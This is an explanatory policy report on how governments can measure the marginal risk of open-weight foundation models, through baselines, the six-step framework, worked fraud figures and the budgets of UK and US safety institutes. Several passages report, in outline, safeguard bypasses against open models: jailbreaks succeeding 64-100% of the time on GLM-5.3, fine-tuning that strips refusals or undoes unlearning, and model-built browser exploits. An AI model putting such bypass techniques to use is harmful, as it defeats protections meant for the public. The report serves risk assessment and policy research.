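# Government Funding and Market Surveillance for Measuring the Risks of Foundation Models

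## What marginal risk is and why governments lack evidence about it

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, such as chat assistants, programming tools and image generators. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer the model, if at all, through a website or a programming interface (an API) that they control. These are closed models. Other developers release open-weight models, or open models, by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

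Governments face competing demands to restrict open models, promote them or leave them alone. The right response depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that a model or its release adds to what would exist without it. Governments know little about this risk, but they can learn more by funding research, tracking the market, requiring developers to disclose what they know and collecting incident reports.

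### Between closed and open

"Closed" and "open" are the ends of a scale. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, divides the scale into seven levels and gives an example of each as of 2023. Google DeepMind did not release Flamingo outside the company. People could talk to Inflection's Pi on a web page. OpenAI let programmers send requests to GPT-4 through an API, and with GPT-3.5 it also let them fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Meta published the weights of Llama 2. BigScience published the weights, data and code for BLOOM but restricted their use, and EleutherAI published the same for GPT-NeoX without restrictions. Llama 2, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX count as open.

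Most open models fall well short of what programmers mean by open source. The analysis behind Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no reason to understate how open these releases were.

A developer can also vary who gets access and when. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, describes two ways to do this. The developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or it can release a model in stages and check for problems at each stage before continuing. Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model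 able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (attacks that use a flaw in software) from start to finish on its own. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company gave the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

### Five properties of open models

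*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written by twenty-five researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, identifies five properties of models whose weights have been released: more people can access the model, they can customise it more deeply, they can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. The paper uses these properties to analyse benefits and risks, but they also explain much of why evidence is scarce.

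Weak monitoring is the main reason governments lack evidence about marginal risk. When somebody uses a closed model, the request passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can record it, look for misuse and count it. When somebody runs a downloaded model on a private machine, nobody else receives a record. Companies that host open models for paying customers are a partial exception, since they at least know which models they are serving. The same local use that prevents monitoring also lets a hospital keep its patients' data in the building.

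The problem is worse because openly released models cannot be recalled. In 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol that no single party controls. Nobody knows how many copies of such a model exist, and anything a government learns about it after its release comes too late to change the decision to release it.

Customisation makes models harder to test, because a result for the model as published may be a poor guide to a version that someone has retrained to drop its refusals. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that this retraining fails, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid such measures. Customisation also lets outside researchers strip the safeguards on purpose and measure the worst case directly.

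Broader access helps researchers most. They don't need a developer's permission, and they can examine a model's internal workings, which an API hides. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. It had to use models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. Closed developers also regularly retire old models, which makes studies of those models impossible to repeat. A downloaded model cannot be recalled, so researchers can repeat a study on the same version. But without the training data, they cannot tell whether a model passed a test because it is capable or because the questions were in the data.

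Outsiders can learn a great deal about what an open model can do but very little about how people use it. The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, but outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to show them.

### Marginal risk

Suppose a hardware shop opens in a town that already has three, and a year later the police find that burglars forced twenty doors with crowbars from the new shop. The shop's marginal risk is the number of burglaries that would not have happened without it. Most of the burglars would otherwise have bought a crowbar from another shop or used a brick, so that number is well below twenty and may be zero. If the shop had been the first to sell a tool that opens any lock silently, the number might be close to twenty. In both cases, the police cannot find the number in their records, because it depends on what would have happened if the shop had never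 opened.

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond a baseline, which has to be stated because the marginal risk depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. NTIA also asks what a future open model would add to the open models already in circulation. A new release might add a fair amount of risk compared with a search engine but none compared with a model released last month.

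Assessments of marginal risk can differ widely from one misuse to another. In 2023 people worried that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They could, but such information was also available on the public internet, so the added risk from it was unproven. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets someone with no skill produce them in quantity. Bengio and colleagues add that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse material of children.

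If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every release can pass a marginal risk comparison while total risk keeps rising. NTIA recognized a version of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Where the proposals came from

The call for governments to gather this evidence came from an argument about restricting open models. By late 2023, US politicians were discussing licences for powerful models and liability for harm done with them. Bommasani and colleagues objected that such rules would burden open developers most, because they cannot control what users do. Their brief, published that December, reviewed the feared kinds of misuse and found little rigorous evidence of marginal risk for most of them. It added that this did not mean the risk was absent.

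In the longer paper of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published misuse studies with a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk and found six of the studies incomplete. They asked funding agencies to pay for research into the risks of open models and to keep it independent of the developers' interests. They also asked competition regulators to measure the economic gains from openness, which they called "largely undocumented in the absence of large-scale economic analyses or market surveillance". (By market surveillance they meant measuring adoption and competition; in EU law the phrase means enforcing product rules.) This second request is more notable because the paper is sympathetic to openness and several of its authors worked for companies that publish or host open models. In making it, they conceded that the case for openness was largely theoretical too.

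The US government was meanwhile conducting its own review. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on open models, and NTIA invited public comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) appeared that July. The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency wrote that the marginal risk of future models would be extremely hard to quantify even if their capabilities could be forecast perfectly. It also feared that a model dangerous enough to justify restrictions might arrive before there was proof of the danger.

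### Open and closed models in late 2026

The models have since changed a great deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones on a general index in December, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported a gap of six to seven months on cyber tests in October. People also use open models heavily. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and seven of those eight came from China. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, so the share across the whole market could be quite different.

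Some early judgements about marginal risk now look out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection as low, having found no evidence of attackers using them successfully. In October 2026 a summary in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, described tests of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and would benefit if open rivals looked reckless, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British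 government's AI Security Institute, reports that the safeguards on earlier open models also barely impeded its tests.

These tests do not measure marginal risk. Closed models had comparable abilities months earlier, defenders can also use GLM-5.3, and a successful exploit in a laboratory does not show that the model has increased actual crime. The low rating from 2024 is probably out of date, but these tests are not enough to establish a new one.

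Whether to restrict open-weight models remains unsettled. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 large US technology companies urged policymakers not to restrict open weights too early, for fear of driving users to Chinese systems. In August the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing before release, which left out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the plan covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though open models might come under review later if their abilities improve sharply. Tests of closed models give some warning of what open models will be able to do a few months later, but the plan exempts open models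 even though their release cannot be reversed.

Governments can test an open model before its weights are published. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by the British institute and its US counterpart, came out on 23 July, about a week before the Chinese developer was due to publish the weights.

### Why private parties produce too little of this evidence

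Knowledge about marginal risk is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it once it is published. A company that runs a careful experiment on whether its model helps people plan an attack bears the whole cost, while its competitors, governments and hospital security teams can read the result for free. The company therefore has reason to spend only what the result is worth to itself, which is much less than what it is worth to everyone.

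Developers also hold much of the data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that the best way to learn how soon open models would match closed ones might be to ask the organisations building them, but that those organisations "may not have the will or obligation" to answer.

Developers can also be worse off for finding and publishing evidence of risk. Bommasani and colleagues described this problem for training data. A developer that publishes its data exposes itself to copyright suits, while one that used the same material without disclosing it runs less risk. They called this a perverse incentive and thought mandatory disclosure might help in some cases. The same incentive applies to tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that publishes an alarming result gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence they could use against it, while a rival that never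 ran the test has no such result to disclose.

Private parties, including Epoch AI, Raschka and Anthropic, produce some evidence. But much of it consists of benchmark scores, which are cheap to collect, and Anthropic's study examined a competitor's product. Experiments that compare people with and without access to a model cost far more, and companies keep their records of real use to themselves.

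### Four instruments

Each of the four public measures answers a different question and has its own blind spot.

| Instrument | Question it can answer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | How much does a model add to what people could do without it? | What real attackers choose to do |
| Market tracking | Who uses which models, for what, and do the expected benefits appear? | Copies running on private machines |
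| Disclosure requirements | What do developers already know about their models' abilities, safeguards and use? | Anything the developer never recorded |
| Incident reporting | What harm has occurred, and how? | Harm that nobody notices or traces to a model |

Research funding addresses the public-good problem directly, because the state pays for research that no single company would fund. Disclosure rules give governments data that developers would rather keep private, but they work much better for closed models, since the developer of an open model may know no more about its users than the government does. For open models, a government has to rely more on experiments, traffic figures from hosting companies, and reports from people who suffer or investigate harm.

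## Defining the risk and the comparison before measuring

Before a government pays for an experiment or asks a developer for data, it has to decide which harm it wants to measure and what it will compare the model with. Two competent teams that skip this step can study the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one assumed the user was a teenager with a search engine and the other assumed a criminal gang that already had good tools.

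### The six steps

The framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to protect it. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse separately. Spear phishing, in which a scammer writes emails that look personal to the recipient, shows how they work:

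1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes what the attacker does, who the attacker is and what resources they have. A lone scammer works differently from a state agency.
2. Estimate the existing risk. How common is spear phishing without open models, and how much does it cost the victims?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Email filters may catch a machine-written scam as easily as a human one, in which case a model that writes fluent scams adds little.
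5. Work out how hard the new risk would be to defend against. Companies can improve their filters, and they can use models to do it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will get cheaper and how quickly scammers will take them up.

The fourth step introduces the baseline, which can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as releasing the same model through an API. An analyst who chooses the API also has to check how well its safeguards work, since people can bypass those too.

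### Seven studies against the framework

Kapoor and colleagues chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which of the six steps it covered. Only the 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six. It established a starting level by finding that less than 1% of the material on forums dedicated to such abuse was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. It also described the laws and moderation tools already used against such material and explained where they fell short.

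The other six studies mostly fell short at the fourth step, showing marginal risk. Four offered no evidence of it and two offered some. Hazell's study of spear phishing clearly described the attacker, a low-skilled person who has a model write the emails, but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues replied that writing is probably a small part of the total cost, since a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep moderators from noticing them. Gopal and colleagues' study of pathogens did not compare the model with information already available on the internet.

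The "six of seven" figure supports only a limited conclusion, because the studies were hand-picked, one per misuse, and a study needed only to discuss openness to qualify. Some lacked the comparison because they never set out to make it. The one on voice cloning dates from 2019. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Their more useful finding is that researchers disagreed without addressing each other's arguments, because each had studied different steps and made different assumptions about the rest.

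### Two worked cases, and how one has aged

Kapoor and colleagues also applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent as considerable, and pointed to real victims. The existing risk was substantial, since a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The fifth step was the most useful for policy. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them, but authorities and platforms can act against versions built specifically for this purpose and against the images themselves.

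The researchers gave automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software, a low rating because attackers could already do much of it with existing tools. These included fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Keeping a model closed also did little to prevent misuse. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in code may well own it, so developers have trouble telling misuse from ordinary work. When the researchers gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2, both found the flaw.

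Under step six, the paper states three assumptions behind that rating: defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

The third assumption has held up worst. In 2026, GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits, which is far beyond spotting a flaw in a page of code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang also writes that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers most want to reach, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

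The first assumption has held up better, partly because developers have acted to make it true. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI. This kind of head start ends when the weights are published.

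The 2024 rating, however, was about finding flaws, while in the Firefox test the model wrote exploits for flaws that public fixes had already revealed. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against treating different cyber threats as one, and said that creating malware needed its own analysis. The Firefox result is therefore more a reason to apply the six steps to a related threat than to overturn the 2024 rating.

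### Putting numbers on the comparison

A simple formula makes the choice of baseline easier to see:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud. All the figures below are invented.

| What the fraudsters use | Chance of success | Successes a year | What the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
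| A safeguarded closed model | 1.4% | 14 | 6 |
| An existing open model | 1.9% | 19 | 1 |
| The new open model | 2.0% | 20 | |

If each successful fraud costs the victim $50,000, the new model adds $500,000, $300,000 or $50,000 of harm a year. A campaigner who said the model doubles the fraud and a developer who said it adds one case would both be telling the truth.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The rise from 1.9% to 2.0% is also about 5%, and it means one extra fraud in 1,000 attempts or 1,000 extra in a million.

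The table assumes the number of attempts is fixed, but it may change. A free model that nobody can monitor might attract people who would never have tried fraud with a closed one. If attempts rose to 1,200, the new model would produce 24 successes, five more than the existing open model instead of one more. Experiments that compare people with and without a model estimate only the chance of success, so a government needs another source for the number of attempts.

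Bengio and colleagues point out that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If banks introduced a check that halved every success rate in the table, the new model would add five frauds over web search instead of ten, even with no restrictions on the model.

A single success rate also doesn't show which attackers it applies to. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal is modelled on medicine, where researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the results.

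For open models, the groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An analyst should therefore test the new model with its safeguards stripped and, if the baseline is an existing open model, strip that one too. Stripping only the new model would exaggerate the risk it adds.

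*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for estimating risk that starts from a baseline without language models. Analysts first estimate each factor from historical frequencies, past cases, incident reports and expert judgement, then assess how a model would change it. The method suits fraud, which has a long history, but works poorly for scenarios where an AI system might escape human control, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

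### Choosing the baseline

The right baseline depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made fraud worse should use web search as the baseline. If it is asking whether a developer should publish a model's weights or keep the model behind an API, the natural baseline is the safeguarded closed model. If it is considering whether to block one more open release, the baseline has to include the models people can already download.

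Developers do not agree on which baseline to use, and they often do not make clear which one they have used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, described its members' practices. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before counting safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with current tools, including open models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not achieve with existing tools. By Meta's standard, the new model in the fraud example adds no risk, because some fraudsters already succeed with a search engine.

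Several companies went further and reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found this reasoning, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen organisations' policies published by October 2025. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm that the rival's safeguards were weaker, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

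The argument has some force, since an attacker who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one. But Williams and colleagues show that it depends on several assumptions. Attackers must know that the rival's model exists and what it can do. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be true of a large open model that needs its own hardware. And the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone.

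These conditions matter just as much when a government uses an existing open model as its baseline. The 1.9% in the fraud example assumes that every fraudster uses that model. If only half of them do and the rest still rely on web search, the actual baseline rate is 1.45%. A new model so well known that every fraudster used it would then add five or six frauds a year instead of one. Availability is a poor proxy for use, so the government needs market tracking to find out which tools people actually use.

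The comparison with rivals works even less well for accidents. If one chatbot already gives dangerous health advice, a second that does the same exposes more people to it.

OpenAI's release of the open model gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a release decision can depend on the baseline. According to Zhang, the larger version came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI accepted that the release could add some new biological capability, but concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models people already had. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this comparison rests on "a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing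 comparable tests. By then, gpt-oss had become part of the baseline for new releases.

### How small steps add up

Suppose there are still 1,000 attempts a year, and five open models come out one after another, each raising the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Chance of success | Successes added over what came before | Successes added over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 2 | 2 |
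| Second | 1.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 1.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 2 | 10 |

A regulator that approves any release adding fewer than three successes will approve all five, and the amount of fraud will double. That regulator would have refused a model that went from 1.0% to 2.0% in one step.

Researchers call this problem "risk creep" or the "boiling frog", among other names, and people on most sides of the debate worry about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes it in its discussion of open models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly, arguing that judging each open release against the last one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

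Still, the moving baseline is the right one for a regulator deciding on a single release. When the fifth model arrives, people already have the fourth and nobody can take it back. Blocking the fifth prevents two frauds, and the other eight will happen anyway. Using the same baseline for a standing rule is a problem, because a rule should be judged by the total harm from all the releases it allows, which can only be measured against a fixed baseline.

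*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares marginal risk with GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation under which a new transport system may not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The French abbreviation means "globally at least as good". Companies' marginal risk tests usually tolerate a small increase in risk, and these increases can accumulate, but GAMAB allows no increase. New trains also tend to replace old ones, while older open models remain available after a new one is released.

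Other industries set absolute limits on risk. US aviation rules say that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, whatever competitors do. AI has no comparable record. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, so the total risk from a model is much harder to estimate than the difference in risk between two models.

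The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed historical baseline could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second point is right. If fraudsters without AI got better at their work and their success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.5%, a comparison with the old figure would overstate the new model's effect by five frauds a year. A government can avoid this by keeping the definition of the baseline fixed, as "what people can do without modern AI", and measuring it again every year or so. It can then publish that comparison next to the one with the latest open model.

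Neither comparison shows how much total risk is too much. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level before adding up increments, a decision that belongs with the thresholds for government action.

### Limits and objections

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their framework. It covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of. It also cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the risks of openness against the benefits or count what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed. It can show that several parties need to act together, such as image model developers and the platforms that host modified versions, but it cannot make them do so.

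The bluntest later criticism is *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its moral objection is that a laboratory running a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable when a second careless laboratory opens. Its practical objections are harder to answer. A developer can make any increase in risk look small by splitting it into smaller steps without slowing down. And if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10% even though each company stays within its allowance.

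The post also claimed that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter showed that this is wrong when any one developer could cause the whole disaster. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. If the first to build one decides the outcome, the chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three points. The author corrected the post, but the new arithmetic supports its original complaint, because the third developer can accurately call its marginal risk small even though the total risk is about 89%.

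Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold all five operators liable anyway.

The comparison is still useful despite these objections. Without it, a government would restrict models for providing information that any library holds. The objections are strongest against companies that use marginal risk to excuse their own conduct, and much weaker against a public body that uses it to identify the source of a new danger, as long as that body also tracks total risk.

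### Scaling scrutiny to the distance from the frontier

The framework by Tse and colleagues applies marginal risk to open releases by setting the amount of scrutiny according to how a model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. For a model well below them, simplified testing and industry self-governance are enough.

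The rule is attractive because it directs effort to releases that might change something, and a university group publishing a small model does not face an audit. But closed frontier models keep improving, so a model that would have needed an audit in January may qualify for light treatment by December with exactly the same abilities. This weakness is easy to miss because the rule resembles ordinary marginal risk reasoning.

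Distance from the frontier is also a poor measure of added risk when attackers cannot use the frontier model's full abilities. Suppose the closed model in the fraud example would give fraudsters a 3% success rate without its safeguards, but only 1.4% with them. An open model with a 2.0% success rate would be well behind the closed model in ability but would still add six frauds a year to what fraudsters could achieve with the closed one. The gap between what the best model can do and what attackers can get from it is wider when a developer gives that model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A government that borrowed the three tiers would do better to define them by what the public can get a model to do.

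Z.AI makes open models that trail the closed ones, so it has an obvious interest in light rules for them. But other parts of the framework are stricter than the tiers suggest. Under the framework, developers should assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights, and set their danger thresholds lower than they would for a closed model. They should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the methods or the form of release. If a model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of ability in cyber attack or biology, they should not release it until they have re-evaluated it, however capable the best closed models are.

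Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that releases can together increase risk substantially even when each looks acceptable on its own. They ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. A single developer is badly placed to do this, because most of the increase may come from other companies' models. A public body that collects results from all developers could do it much better.

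## Paying for independent research

A public body that tracks risk across all developers needs money for researchers, computing power and experiments. In *Recommendations*, a chapter of its 2024 review, NTIA called for research inside government, and for grants and computing time for researchers outside it. It admitted that the US government could not yet monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. How much a government should spend to improve its ability to do so depends on how much the evidence would be worth to it.

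### What a study is worth

Suppose a government has to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights. In this invented example, release has an 80% chance of a net benefit of $1 billion and a 20% chance of a net loss of $10 billion. On average, release loses $1.2 billion (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10), so a government with no further evidence restricts the model, which gives a net benefit of zero.

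A perfect study would show whether the model was beneficial, and the government would permit release only if it was. The government would then gain 0.8 × $1 billion = $0.8 billion on average, which is the most that any research on this decision can be worth.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time for each kind of model, and the government acts on the result.

| The model is | The study finds it | Probability | The government | Effect on the average |
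|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Safe | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Permits release | +$0.64 billion |
| Beneficial | Dangerous | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Restricts | 0 |
| Harmful | Safe | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Permits release | −$0.40 billion |
| Harmful | Dangerous | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Restricts | 0 |

The total is $240 million, so the study is worth buying at any price below that, even though it is wrong one time in five.

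A slightly more accurate study, one that is right 90% of the time, is worth $0.52 billion, more than twice as much as the original. A study that is right less than about 71% of the time is worth nothing, because the government would do better to ignore it and keep restricting. Halving the rate of missed dangers raises the value of the original study to $0.44 billion, while halving the rate of false alarms raises it only to $0.32 billion. With these numbers, extra money should go first to reducing missed dangers.

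A government inclined to permit release can gain nearly as much from the same study. If the chance of harm is only 5%, release is worth $0.45 billion on average, so the government permits it by default. The study adds $0.21 billion, this time by stopping some harmful releases. At a 1% chance of harm, it adds nothing, because the test raises so many false alarms that the government would sensibly ignore a warning.

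The result must also be able to change the decision. The White House testing plan of August 2026 left out open models, so under that plan even an alarming result would not hold back an open model's release. The result might still help banks and hospitals prepare, a benefit the example doesn't include.

The weak point of this calculation is the 20% chance of harm, because a government that knows little about marginal risk can't tell whether the chance is 20% or 2%, and the study's value depends heavily on that figure. The calculation is more useful for deciding what kind of study to buy than for defending a particular budget.

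### Government institutes

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists fifteen policies that would help governments produce evidence about AI. One is to have a national institute that researches risks and tests models. As of February 2025, the paper counted such institutes in Canada, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and employs more than 100 technical staff. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

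In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute had used its funding to test more than 30 advanced models and run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. AISI also gives away testing software that other governments, companies and academics use. Its comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks bears most directly on marginal risk, and it has since repeated that comparison with newer models.

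The American equivalent is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST received $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million for the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money.

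The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that the centre has about $15 million, counting a loan from a federal technology fund as well as the $10 million from Congress. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. It also estimates that one specialist costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the money from Congress would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

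The $84 million estimate is a better guide to how much the US needs to spend than IFP's comparison with the UK, because it starts from tasks and staff. IFP says the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of government spending, but testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Grants, computing time and commissioned studies

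Grants bring in researchers who would not join a government institute, and they let several teams try different approaches to the same question. The British grants are small. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting infrastructure and other systems society relies on. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with the same limit per project.

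The Alignment Project is larger. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. This research is useful, but it doesn't show what a model adds to what people can already do. A government that wants evidence of that marginal risk has to ask for it in the call for proposals.

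UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to general AI research over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times what DSIT planned for AISI over the same period, not counting the Treasury's addition.

Governments also support research by providing computing time. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that the US National Science Foundation will start with ten regional hubs. The foundation is also setting up a centre to run the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for researchers. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will operate the centre, according to Jamison (2026) in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. Britain plans to expand its own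 pool twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. These programmes serve AI research in general. NTIA suggested giving priority on such machines to research on the risks and benefits of foundation models, which would cost little beyond the machines themselves.

A test that uses too little computing time can miss a danger. In July 2026 AISI showed that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low cap understates what a model can do. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. In the worked example, missing a danger was the costlier mistake. IFP's budget sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which looks low given AISI's finding.

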